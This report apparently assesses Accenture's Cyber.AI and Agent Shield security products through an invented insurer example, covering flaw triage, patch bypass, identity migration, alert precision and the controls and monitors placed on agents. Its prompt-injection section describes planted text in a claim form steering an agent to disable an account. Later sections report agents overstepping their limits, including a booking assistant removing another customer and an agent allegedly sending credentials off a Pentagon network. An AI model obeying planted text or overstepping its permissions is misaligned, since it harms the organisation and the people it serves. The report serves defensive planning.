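The insurer is still better off in some ways. The flaws were there before the scanner found them, and the programmers now fix 20 a week instead of 15. With good triage, those will be the 20 most dangerous. But repairs have risen by only a third, while findings have more than tripled. If the team fixes flaws in the order they arrive, or picks the easy ones, the benefit could be small. Confirming 50 findings a week also takes time, possibly from the same programmers who do the repairs. And a list of 1,560 unfixed flaws would be very useful to an attacker who stole it.

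Anthropic has run into a similar problem. Over six months, it used its models to scan important open-source software and found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities. A person has to check each one before any repair can begin, and by October 2026 people had reviewed only about 6,000.

Reports from outsiders can also overwhelm a team. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, permanently closed their bug bounty, which rewarded people for reporting flaws, after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of valid reports below 5%. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, paused its Internet Bug Bounty in March 2026 because it couldn't keep up with the volume.

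The time from starting a scan to putting a working repair into use is a better measure than scan turnaround. Anthropic reported in April that early users of Claude Security consistently named this as the metric they cared about, and that several teams had gone from a scan to an applied patch in one sitting. Accenture's turnaround figure covers only the time until the scan result arrives. If a repair takes 30 days after a four-day scan, cutting the scan to an hour shortens the whole process from 34 days to about 30, or 12%.

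### Whether the patches work

AI can also write patches, which might let the insurer fix 50 flaws a week instead of 20. But a patch can block the attack a tester tried and still leave another way in.

*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tested how often an attacker can get past a patch, using 101 publicly known vulnerabilities in real software. One AI agent wrote a working attack on each flaw, and a second agent wrote a patch that blocked it. The first agent then tried to get past the patch. In the main experiment, both agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the attacking agent found another way to exploit the same flaw in 41 of the 101 runs. With models from three other companies, the rate ranged from 31% to 47%. Some of the new attacks may have been close variations on the old ones, but they all worked.

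Human programmers make the same kind of mistake. In 2016, the maintainers of a Java library added a check to keep unpacked files inside the right folder. The check compared folder names letter by letter, so it also accepted a neighbouring folder whose name began the same way. The maintainers fixed the flaw more than nine years later.

The researchers' remedy was to turn every successful attack into a test that the final patch had to pass. They then measured the patches against attacks that people had written separately and that the agents had never seen. The table compares this method with a single attempt at a patch:

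| Measure | Single attempt | Repeated attack and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attacks that the official fix also stops | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Blocked attacks that the official fix lets through | 42.1% | 62.5% |
| Average cost per vulnerability | $0.45 | $2.09 |

The method costs more than four times as much, but $2.09 is still very little compared with the cost of a programmer's time. It doesn't prove that a patch is complete, because the agent may have missed another attack that would work. For Cyber.AI customers, rerunning the original attack is not a sufficient retest. Accenture hasn't described how Cyber.AI checks its repairs.

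### Safeguards that block legitimate tests

Testers often have to try to exploit a flaw to prove it is real, and a request to do that looks much the same from the system's owner as from a criminal. As a result, the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's models sometimes block legitimate testers too.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains where the line falls. Any customer can use the generally available models to review code, patch known flaws and triage alerts. Work such as proving that an attack succeeds, or carrying out an authorised penetration test, may trigger a block. The programme relaxes the safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has checked, and since October 2026 it has had three levels of access:

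| Level | Main uses | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests and developing attack tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but longer at present |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

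Applicants must prove who they are, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security controls. The requirements get stricter at each level. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer accept API keys, the long passwords that programs use to connect to a service. By default, members must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

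Approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A security company that wants to use this access for clients needs separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the company's staff operate Claude and the client receives only finished work. It also accepts some defensive products, provided customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

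Cyber.AI could fall into any of these groups, depending on who operates it and what the client can see. If Accenture's staff run a penetration test and give the client a report, the managed-service route might apply. If clients type their own instructions to Claude, that part of the platform could not currently get relaxed safeguards. Accenture has not said whether it has or needs approval for Cyber.AI. A client could also avoid some of the problem by scanning its own code with Claude Security, which runs on Mythos. The client does not need to join the programme to do this, because it receives the findings but has no direct access to the model.

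The safeguards may still block some requests from approved users while Anthropic refines them. A platform that mishandles these blocks can distort test results. For example, if Claude refuses to test 40 of the insurer's 500 APIs and the software records "no vulnerabilities found", the insurer will believe that all 500 are safe. The software should record those 40 as "not tested" and exclude them from coverage.

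## Managing access and responding to attacks

Many intruders log in with a real account instead of exploiting a flaw in an application. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency that helps organisations deal with attacks, found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* lists them as misuse of valid accounts, phishing, attacks on public-facing applications and attacks on remote services. Phishing often ends in a stolen password too, so controlling what each user can access limits the damage from at least two of the four.

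### Moving to a new identity platform

An identity platform stores a company's accounts, checks logins and controls what each user may do in each application. Companies replace theirs when the software ages, or when they buy another company and inherit a second one. Suppose the insurer is moving 6,000 staff and 400 applications to a new platform.

The first step is to list every account. The insurer can check staff accounts fairly easily against its personnel records. Software accounts are harder to identify, because the person who set one up may have retired without telling anyone what it does. An AI agent can search code and logs for signs of each account's purpose, and can work out that "jokafor2" in the claims system belongs to Joy Okafor in the personnel records. If it confuses two people with the same name, one of them gets the other's access.

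The team then works out what each account is allowed to do and how to set the same permissions on the new platform. Old systems often grant access through groups with cryptic names, and groups can sit inside other groups. An agent can read the documentation and propose a match for each group much faster than a person could. But suppose the old platform has a group called Claims-All, which contains all 900 claims handlers, each limited to their own cases. If the agent takes the name to mean access to all claims, every handler will be able to open any customer's medical file.

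Copying every permission across would also copy years of mistakes. The agent can compare permissions with login records and list accounts that nobody has used for 90 days, as well as employees who can both create and approve a payment. But some rarely used accounts are still needed. For example, the program that sends out tax statements logs in once a year, so removing its account in March would cause no trouble until January. Disabling the account instead of deleting it wouldn't prevent the failure, but would make it quick to fix.

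Before moving the first application, the insurer needs a way to switch back. It can keep the old platform running for a few weeks and set up emergency administrator accounts that work without the new one. Otherwise a bad setting could lock out the people who have to correct it. Running two platforms is also risky, because when an employee leaves, someone must close her account on both.

Applications then move to the new platform in groups, starting with those that can fail without much harm, like the canteen menu, and ending with payments. Some older applications need new code before they can accept logins from the platform, and an agent could draft that code.

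After each move, the team has to test what people can't do as well as what they can. A claims handler who loses access to her cases will phone the help desk within minutes, but people rarely report having too much access. With 40 job roles and 400 applications, there are 16,000 combinations to check. An agent can help write the tests, but an ordinary program can run them more cheaply and in the same way every time.

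An agent that changes permissions needs a powerful account of its own, and limiting such accounts is part of Agent Shield's intended job.

The only client story in the launch release, about the unnamed Fortune 500 agriculture company, concerns this kind of work. Accenture wrote that Cyber.AI's agents helped the company improve its IAM operations and speed up identity platform migrations "with greater precision and confidence". "Precision" is general praise here, not a measured share of correct results. Accenture published no figures, including how long the migrations took, and didn't compare them with migrations that didn't use Cyber.AI.

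Accenture doesn't appear to have named a Cyber.AI client since. The story shows that a large company has used the product for access management, but not how well it worked. A buyer could ask Accenture for a call with the company to find out how many people the migrations locked out.

### From an alert to recovery

Large companies usually watch for attacks from a security operations centre, where analysts work through alerts from many monitoring tools. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports a load of tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. Many of the rest come from rules that work as intended but flag legitimate activity, and an analyst must check the circumstances before dismissing them.

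For example, an account might download 4,000 of the insurer's claims at three in the morning. Detection happens when a monitoring rule picks up the unusual volume and raises an alert. In triage, an analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as an auditor's scheduled export, and finds none. During the investigation, she finds that the account belongs to a claims handler who is on holiday. Last week, a phishing email led him to type his password into a fake login page, and three colleagues received the same email.

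Containment means stopping the attack from spreading. The team suspends the account, ends its open sessions and checks the three colleagues' accounts. To recover, it issues new passwords, removes anything the intruder left behind and tells the customers whose files the intruder copied.

An agent could help throughout, because much of this work is looking things up in different tools. It could also draft the final report for managers, auditors and lawyers, but someone should check the draft. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that AI wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. When analysts wrote summaries with AI help, the help could save them effort, and the summaries were easier to read.

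An agent that recommends suspending an account is giving advice, and a person can reject it. An agent that suspends the account itself saves time if the attack is real and causes harm if it isn't. The insurer might set its rules like this:

| Action | Harm if the alert is false | Time to undo | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add login history to the alert | None | None needed | Automatic |
| Suspend one employee's account | One person can't work | Minutes | Automatic, with someone on call to reverse it |
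| Suspend the payment program's account | No customer gets paid | Minutes, plus hours to clear the queue | Human approval |
| Shut down the claims server | Customers can't file claims | Hours | Human approval |
| Wipe a server | Loss of data and evidence | Impossible without a backup | Human approval, after making a copy |

Suspending an account that the business depends on stops the business, whereas suspending an employee's account only inconveniences that employee, even though both use the same command and are equally easy to reverse. An agent therefore has to check what an account is for before it acts, and the records it relies on may be wrong.

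Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs recommends a similar division in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*. Companies would approve low-risk, reversible actions in advance, with tested ways to undo them, and require human approval for anything with broad or uncertain effects. The NCSC and its international partners are more cautious. An NCSC post that New Business republished advises organisations to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks.

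Defensive work can interrupt a business even when the threat is real. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* attributes outages at banks and the US National Security Agency in November 2026 to a rapid series of patches for flaws that AI had found.

Accenture also sells a managed service, separate from Cyber.AI, for detecting and responding to attacks. Six days before the Cyber.AI launch, Accenture (2026) announced AI agents for a version of that service built on Microsoft's security products. The agents are meant to handle "routine threat scenarios" while security teams focus on priorities. The announcement doesn't mention Cyber.AI, so a buyer who mainly wants round-the-clock monitoring should ask which of the two services Accenture is offering.

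### Why most alarms are false

Real attacks are so rare among alerts that even a good triage system will mostly raise false alarms. In this invented example, the insurer has 10,000 alerts, 10 of which are real attacks. Its system catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other alerts.

| | Real attacks | Other alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | About 100 | About 109 |
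| Not flagged | 1 | About 9,890 | About 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Precision is 9 ÷ 109, or about 8%. Roughly 11 out of 12 alarms are false, although the system is wrong about only 1% of harmless alerts.

The system is still very useful. If an analyst needs 15 minutes per alert, checking 109 alerts instead of all 10,000 cuts the work from 2,500 hours to about 27. But the system misses one attack, which is among the 9,891 alerts that nobody reads. Reviewing a random 500 of those would have about a 5% chance of finding it.

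Catching all 10 attacks would raise precision only to about 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 47%. Overall accuracy, which suppliers often quote, is almost meaningless here. The insurer's system classifies 99% of alerts correctly, but a system that dismissed every alert would score 99.9% and miss every attack.

The same arithmetic applies to published tests of AI models. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave several models 100 alerts, half of them real attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all 50 attacks and 46 of the 50 false alerts, for an accuracy of 96%. But its four mistakes on the false alerts amount to a false-alarm rate of 8%. At that rate, the insurer's 10,000 alerts would produce about 809 alarms, 10 of them real, for a precision of just over 1%.

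On a second set of 35 alerts, the model caught four of the five attacks and wrongly flagged three of the 30 false alerts. These samples are too small to estimate a false-alarm rate precisely. GPT-5 did better at dismissing false alerts, and newer models may do better still. A buyer should ask for a supplier's false-alarm rate measured on real and false alerts in their natural proportions, not an even mixture.

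Decoys are one way to get better alarms. The insurer could leave a file of fake passwords where no employee has a reason to look, so almost anyone who opens it would be an intruder. AI attackers seem especially likely to fall for decoys. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports research by the security company Horizon3 in which 21 AI models fell for them 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers.

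### Studies of AI help for analysts

Two studies from 2025 compared analysts who had AI help with those who didn't. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) gives results for a Dropzone AI product that investigates alerts.

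| | Bono | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 167 analysts from outside Microsoft | 148 participants |
| Task | Classify 25 emails | Investigate two alerts, one about cloud storage and one about failed logins |
| Accuracy with and without AI | 0.93 and 0.53 on F1, a score that combines precision and recall | 97% and 86% on the first alert, 85% and 81% on the second |
| Time | Up to 6.5 times as many threats found per minute | 45% and 61% faster |
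| Organisation behind it | Microsoft, which sells the agent | The alliance and Dropzone AI, which sells the product |

Bono calculated the 6.5 figure by estimating how analysts would have done if they had skipped the emails the agent judged harmless, as customers of the real product do. In the trial, the analysts read all 25 emails. The shorter queue accounts for 83% of the gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations account for the other 17%. On the full queue, analysts with the agent finished about 11% sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

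Both headline results also assume that the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the 93 emails from which Bono drew the test, but its precision and recall were around 80% on Microsoft's larger internal samples. At those rates, the gain falls to about five times and the F1 score to 0.77, which are still large improvements.

Bono included some wrong verdicts to see how analysts handle an agent's mistakes. When the agent had cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts judging the same emails without the agent. Bono concludes that showing people the cleared emails has little benefit because they tend to agree with the agent.

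Skipping the emails that the agent clears saves analysts a great deal of time, but his figures also suggest that they would miss some malicious ones. If the agent flags 80 of 100 malicious emails, analysts confirm 88% of those, or about 70. If they also read the 20 that the agent cleared, they would catch 54% of them, or about 11 more. Analysts working without the agent caught 79 in 100, although the trial was too small to show that this was really better than 70.

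The announcement of the alliance's study says that analysts using AI were 22–29% more accurate, but the scores for each alert, which appear in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025), work out to improvements of only 13% and 5%. The announcement may use a broader measure, since CIO Influence notes that the study also scored completeness and detail. Dropzone AI's *CSA Benchmark Study First Proof of AI's Real Impact in the SOC* calls the study "independent", although the report carries the company's name.

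Everyday use looks more modest than use in either experiment. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a study of 45 analysts who asked GPT-4 3,090 questions over ten months. The most common uses were understanding commands (31%) and writing or editing text (22%), and only some of the analysts kept using it. GPT-4 is now very old, and agents that can search a company's tools can do more.

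None of these studies tested Cyber.AI. Based on their results, a good agent would probably save analysts time, but how much depends heavily on how many alerts people stop reading.

### Whether attacks now take hours

McDougald's claim that AI has cut attack timelines from weeks to hours is central to Accenture's case for Cyber.AI. He gave no evidence for it in the launch release or in his interview with AI Spectrum, where the starting point became "weeks or months".

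Later reports support his claim for parts of an attack. In July 2026, the NCSC said that attackers with AI could already scout a target and find its vulnerabilities in minutes rather than weeks, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The Straits Times cites a Microsoft report from October, which found that the time attackers need to find login details, move deeper into a network and steal data had fallen from days to minutes.

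However, an attack takes at least as long as its slowest stage, and AI is better at some stages than others. The Straits Times also reports that the security company Ensign InfoSecurity tested ten leading models. All ten broke into the test system, which Ensign called a "trivial task", but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently. None of these reports gives the average length of a complete attack with and without AI. A drop from "weeks to hours" is believable for some attacks, but Accenture hasn't shown that it is typical.

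Attacks also took longer to increase than the launch suggested. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise". Attackers were using software built for authorised security testing, together with cheap AI models.

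The launch release relies instead on the World Economic Forum survey in which AI-related vulnerabilities ranked as the fastest-growing cyber risk. Accenture helped produce the survey report and sells a remedy for the risk. "AI-related vulnerabilities" is also a loose term that could include weaknesses in a company's own AI tools as well as attackers' use of AI. The fastest-growing risk may also still be smaller than others.

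The NCSC's November findings come from real incidents, which makes them better evidence of what attackers do, but they cover only what the agency can see, and many victims never report an attack. The NCSC agrees with Accenture that AI makes attacks faster, but found that attackers were not exploiting any new kinds of weakness. It said good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools may be stealthier.

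Good practice here is fairly ordinary. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists the NCSC's advice, which includes knowing which systems face the internet, closing off those that don't need to, fixing flaws, limiting how many requests an account can make and using strong logins. If the insurer has left an old test API open to the internet, an AI attacker may find it in minutes, and closing it might take an engineer an afternoon.

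These findings partly support Accenture's case. A company that can't list its own accounts and APIs could use help with these tasks, and Cyber.AI may be good at them, but the company could also do them with its existing tools and staff. The findings give less support to automatic response, because the attacks the NCSC described mostly succeed where basic protections are missing. The agency does expect AI to become the best defence against such attacks once defensive programmes have matured.

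That time may be short. On 1 December, the NCSC warned of a further step up in AI capabilities after two models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the test contained no planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in. The NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. If the insurer takes two weeks to release a repair, it would have to test and approve changes much faster, without causing an outage like the one the banks had in November.

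## Monitoring AI agents with Agent Shield

Accenture intends Agent Shield to supervise AI agents while they work. McDougald told AI Spectrum that many companies using agents can't tell what all of them are doing or whether they are working as intended. He described four functions:

- finding out which agents are running and how they are behaving
- controlling their non-human identities
- detecting threats
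- constraining an agent's behaviour when necessary.

It is unclear whose agents Agent Shield covers. McDougald spoke of agents "operating in enterprise environments", which could include a customer-service agent that another supplier built for the insurer. He also spoke of agents working on security tasks, which sounds more like the agents in Cyber.AI's own library. Accenture can make its own agents ask permission before they act, because it controls how they work. Doing the same for another company's agent would require that company's cooperation or some control over the systems the agent uses.

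### What is available now

Public information doesn't show which of these functions customers can use today. Accenture's launch release leaves this open by using both "includes" and "will deliver". The release's legal notice lists "will" among the words that mark forward-looking statements, and warns that such statements don't guarantee future performance. Such notices are routine for listed companies, but this one is another reason not to read "will deliver" as a description of a finished product.

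McDougald was similarly careful in his interview, saying Agent Shield "is intended to help" organisations keep their agents organised and secure. Accenture doesn't appear to have since announced that the controls are ready. Accenture's *Secure AI and Agentic AI*, a web page about its services for protecting AI systems, mentioned neither Cyber.AI nor Agent Shield in a copy saved in April 2026. That was only a month after the launch, so the page may have been out of date.

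Accenture also works with other companies' products for controlling agents. Okta, which sells identity platforms, advertises a joint offer with Accenture in its brochure *Strengthening identity security in the age of agentic AI* (2026). The offer is meant to let agents connect to applications without unlimited permanent access, and to detect risky identity settings. Agent Shield may rely on partners' products for some functions, so a customer that already pays for Okta would want to know what Agent Shield adds.

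### The controls an agent needs

Accenture hasn't published Agent Shield's design, but government agencies have published advice on controlling AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote the most detailed guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, with the NCSC and four other agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released it on 1 May. Agent Shield may or may not follow this advice.

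The agencies recommend starting with an inventory of approved agents. The insurer would record each agent's job, its permissions and the person responsible for it. If an agent starts locking out staff at night, someone has to know what it is for and have the authority to stop it. The insurer should regularly compare the inventory with the agents that are running, and deny access to any unlisted agent.

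Each agent also needs its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys to prove it. If five agents share an account and one deletes a file, the log won't show which one did it, and disabling the account would stop all five.

That identity should come with the least access the agent needs. The agencies give the example of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it only needs its user's. This principle is harder to apply to an AI agent than to an ordinary program, because the agent chooses its own steps. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks how a company can set the least access for an agent whose actions it can't fully predict, but leaves the question open. A company could give a new agent read-only permission, then check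 which of the refused requests were necessary.

An agent's credentials should expire when its job is done. A stolen token that lasts 15 minutes can be used for at most 15 minutes, whereas a stolen password might work for a year. Short-lived credentials protect much less against an attacker who can influence the agent itself, because the agent can keep requesting new ones.

A separate program should check each action against the company's rules just before the agent takes it, not only when the agent starts. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company connects a scheduling tool to its customer-support agent, and an attacker later takes over the tool. The agent still relies on permissions that the company checked at the start, so the attacker can use it to reach customers' accounts and then the agents that handle billing and refunds.

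Some actions should wait for a person's approval. The agencies advise that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which ones. That decision depends on how much damage a mistake could do and how easily someone could undo it. For example, the insurer might let an agent suspend one employee's account on its own but require approval before it wipes a server.

Logs let the insurer reconstruct what happened. They should record what the agent read, which tools it used, and its final action, and the agent shouldn't be able to change them. The agencies warn that these logs can become so large and repetitive that staff struggle to find anything useful.

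Finally, the insurer needs a way to stop an agent mid-task. Closing the program may not be enough, because the agent may have started other agents or left jobs running elsewhere. Cancelling its credentials prevents further access, as long as the systems it uses recheck them. Someone then has to find the half-finished work and complete or reverse it.

Many of the necessary standards already exist for people and ordinary software. Booth and colleagues are considering OAuth for granting access and SCIM for creating and removing accounts across many systems. The harder part is adapting these standards to agents. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that NIST's paper drew more than 600 formal responses. His talk on the next steps was scheduled for 10 November. A buyer can ask which existing standards Agent Shield supports, but NIST's practical guide for agents is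 still at an early stage.

The agencies' advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks without sensitive data would, taken literally, rule out much of what Cyber.AI is for. Booth and colleagues list security agents as a possible use but note that they carry extra risk because security data is so sensitive. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations adopting AI in cyber defence to start with lower-risk uses and expand agents' permissions and independence later. This more flexible approach seems more realistic for a company whose attackers also use AI, provided the early uses really are low-risk.

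### An agent asks to disable an account

In this invented example, an account belonging to a claims handler on holiday has downloaded 4,000 of the insurer's claims. An AI agent that responds to attacks requests permission to disable the account.

1. The agent sends the request to a policy program, with the alert number and its reasons.
2. The program confirms the agent's identity, finds it in the inventory and checks that its role includes disabling staff accounts.
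3. The program looks at the insurer's own records. A monitoring rule has raised an alert about this account, the account has no special powers, and the agent has disabled only one other account in the past hour.
4. The program issues a credential that can disable this one account and expires after five minutes.
5. The identity platform disables the account and ends its open sessions. Otherwise, an intruder who had already logged in might be able to carry on.
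6. The analyst on call receives a message with the evidence and a way to restore the account.

The same agent might make other requests during the investigation:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the claims handler's login history | Allowed | The agent needs it, and reading it changes nothing |
| Disable the claims handler's account | Allowed, and the analyst notified | There is an alert, and the analyst can quickly reverse it |
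| Disable the account of the only database engineer on duty | Sent for approval | A mistake could delay the response to a real attack |
| Disable a sixth account within an hour | Sent for approval | The attack may be spreading, or the agent may have malfunctioned |
| Disable an account that has no alert | Refused | Only the agent's own reasoning supports the request |
| Delete the claims handler's account | Refused | Deletion could destroy evidence and is outside the agent's role |
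| Raise its own limit of five accounts an hour | Refused | Agents can't change their own permissions |

For the claims handler's account, the log would record the agent's identity, the alert, the agent's reasons, the rule that allowed the action and the time of each step. It should also include confirmation from the identity platform that the account is disabled, because permission to disable it doesn't prove that it was disabled. For requests that need approval, the log would also record who decided and what evidence that person saw.

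Refused requests belong in the log too. If an agent that normally has one request refused a week has 30 refused in an hour, something has probably gone wrong with it, even though the rules have prevented any damage so far.

The rules also need to cover approval requests that nobody answers. If the analyst is asleep, the request to disable the engineer's account could go to a second person after ten minutes. It shouldn't be approved automatically, because the purpose of asking is to have a person decide.

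### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will treat it as an instruction. The attack works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text. Developers can label which is which and train the model to follow the labels, but the model may still mistake one for the other.

An attacker could describe a damaged car in the insurer's claim form, then add a fake notice from the security team asking for a certain fraud investigator's account to be disabled. A person reading the claim would find this very odd, but an agent reading it during an investigation might follow the instruction. Emails, web pages and log entries can also contain such text. In the agencies' example, a phishing email leads an agent that monitors email to download malicious software.

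Checking the agent's identity doesn't help here, because the request comes from the insurer's real agent, with a current credential and a role that includes disabling accounts. Security people call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without permission gets a trusted program to act for them. Such an attack can also be harder to notice. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker gains control of a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took those actions.

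Filters can look for suspicious instructions before the agent reads a document, but the agencies say that such controls only "partially mitigate" the risks. It is therefore important to limit what the agent can do if it is fooled. The policy program would check the insurer's records rather than rely on the text that misled the agent, and it would refuse to disable the fraud investigator's account because no monitoring rule had raised an alert about that account.

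This check has a weakness too. The attacker could type the wrong password into the investigator's login page 50 times, which might raise an alert. The agent could then disable her account without reading any malicious text, and every check would pass. The insurer could reduce this risk by treating failed logins differently from successful ones, blocking the address the failed attempts come from instead of locking out the investigator.

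It also matters who gives the agent its instructions. In another scenario from the agencies, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security patch on all the company's devices and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to do both, so it deletes the logs, which the employee could not have deleted himself. A better system would check the employee's permissions as well as the agent's. Booth and colleagues plan to look at ways to link agents to the people they act for, partly so that someone remains accountable.

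An agent can also do the wrong thing without being attacked. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on news reports about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega* says Anthropic explained that agents may look for another route when they meet an obstacle, especially if their instructions are ambiguous.

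These cases are a good argument for runtime protection, since a login check would not have caught the problem. But they also show how much the rules have to cover. A rule allowing an agent to "manage bookings" would have let it remove the other customer, and someone would have had to anticipate that possibility to write a stricter rule.

### False alarms and delay

Runtime protection will sometimes stop an agent that is doing its job properly. If the insurer's agents take 40,000 harmless actions a day and the monitor wrongly stops 0.5% of them, there will be 200 false alarms a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take a person ten hours.

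Stopping an action can do more harm than raising a false alert, because it interrupts work. For example, an agent moving accounts to a new identity platform might have removed a group of employees from the old platform but not yet added them to the new one. If the monitor stops the agent there, those employees can't work. The insurer could avoid this by having the monitor check the whole move before it starts, or by making sure the agent can always restore the previous state.

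A monitor that asks for approval too often can also make human approval less reliable. Bono's trial of a Microsoft agent found that people tend to agree with an agent's verdict. Someone who gets 200 requests a day has even less time to question each one. Asking for approval of only the five most dangerous actions would probably be safer than asking about everything that looks slightly unusual.

Automatic checks need not cause much delay. If each takes a twentieth of a second, they add 100 seconds to a mission of 2,000 actions. Waiting 20 minutes for a person is a much bigger problem if an intruder can steal data in less time. The insurer could let the agent immediately take a smaller step, such as blocking large downloads from the account, while a person considers whether to disable the account.

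The insurer must also decide what happens if the monitor fails. The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people. Stopping prevents unsupervised actions, but it could leave the insurer without its automatic defences during an attack. Its staff would need to know how to disable accounts and isolate servers by hand.

Accenture has published no false-alarm rate for Agent Shield and no figures on how much it slows agents down. It also hasn't said whether the monitor relies on fixed rules, an AI model or both. If a model makes the decisions, malicious text could mislead the monitor as well as the agent.

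### Agents that the monitor can't see

A monitor can only supervise agents it knows about. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* warns that agents are spreading faster than some companies can keep track of them. At the insurer, a programmer might install a coding agent without telling anyone, or a supplier might add an agent to accounting software the insurer already uses. The agencies add that an agent can create other agents, and that some of the tools agents use may be outside the monitor's reach.

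Agents that use an employee's account may be the hardest to find, because their requests appear to the insurer's systems to come from the employee. The security team can look for indirect signs, such as network traffic to AI companies or an account that opens files faster than anyone could read them. However, some agents work slowly, and some employees use AI services with permission.

Access controls in the systems that hold the data can help with agents that the monitor has missed. *Enterprise security moves to the database for AI agents* (Albertson, 2026) reports that Accenture uses Oracle Deep Data Security to enforce access as agents spread. If the insurer's database only lets a claims handler see her own cases, an agent using her account can still copy all of those cases, but it can't see anyone else's.

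On 29 October 2026, WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that an Accenture contractor had connected an agent of this kind to a sensitive Pentagon system through a personal Claude Code account. *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report. The contractor allegedly gave the agent their own login details so that it could write code and set up cloud servers, which also gave it administrative access. The agent reportedly ran for two months on a network that the Pentagon uses for unclassified information. The system held unclassified material that needs review before release.

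The agent also appears to have sent login details and a map of the network to an outside website. NIST had reportedly flagged the site as high-risk because a flaw there could let attackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* says there is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in this case.

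An Accenture spokesperson told WIRED that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that the company had met its legal and contractual obligations. Accenture did not say who the investigators were. According to IBTimes UK, Accenture also did not clarify whether it was denying that the agent had been connected at all. The Pentagon said it does not comment on the status of its systems.

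WIRED's sources also said Accenture should have reported the incident to the government within 72 hours but did not. The 72-hour rule applies only to certain contractors and incidents, and nobody has publicly established whether it applied here.

No source links the allegation to Cyber.AI or Agent Shield. The agent allegedly ran on a personal account, so the allegation is not evidence of how well either product works. But if WIRED's report is correct, an inventory of approved agents would not have included this one, and its activity would have appeared in the system under the contractor's own login. The insurer could make a similar incident less likely by accepting logins only from devices it manages and blocking connections from sensitive systems to unapproved websites. Accenture hasn't said whether Agent Shield can detect an agent using a person's account.

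## Comparing suppliers and checking Accenture's record

A company can get Claude's help with security without hiring Accenture. When Anthropic opened Claude Security to business customers in April 2026, it described three routes: using Claude directly, buying a security product with Claude built in, and hiring a services firm.

Claude Security is the simplest choice for a company that already uses Claude. An administrator can switch it on without anyone having to write software or build an agent. It finds flaws in code and proposes fixes, but the insurer's own staff have to review and apply them. It doesn't move accounts to a new identity platform or investigate suspicious downloads.

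CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, TrendAI and Wiz are building Claude into their own security products. If the insurer already uses one of these to watch its cloud systems, the product has much of the data an AI agent would need. But each product has data on only part of the company, so an insurer with four of them could end up with four agents that have no access to each other's work.

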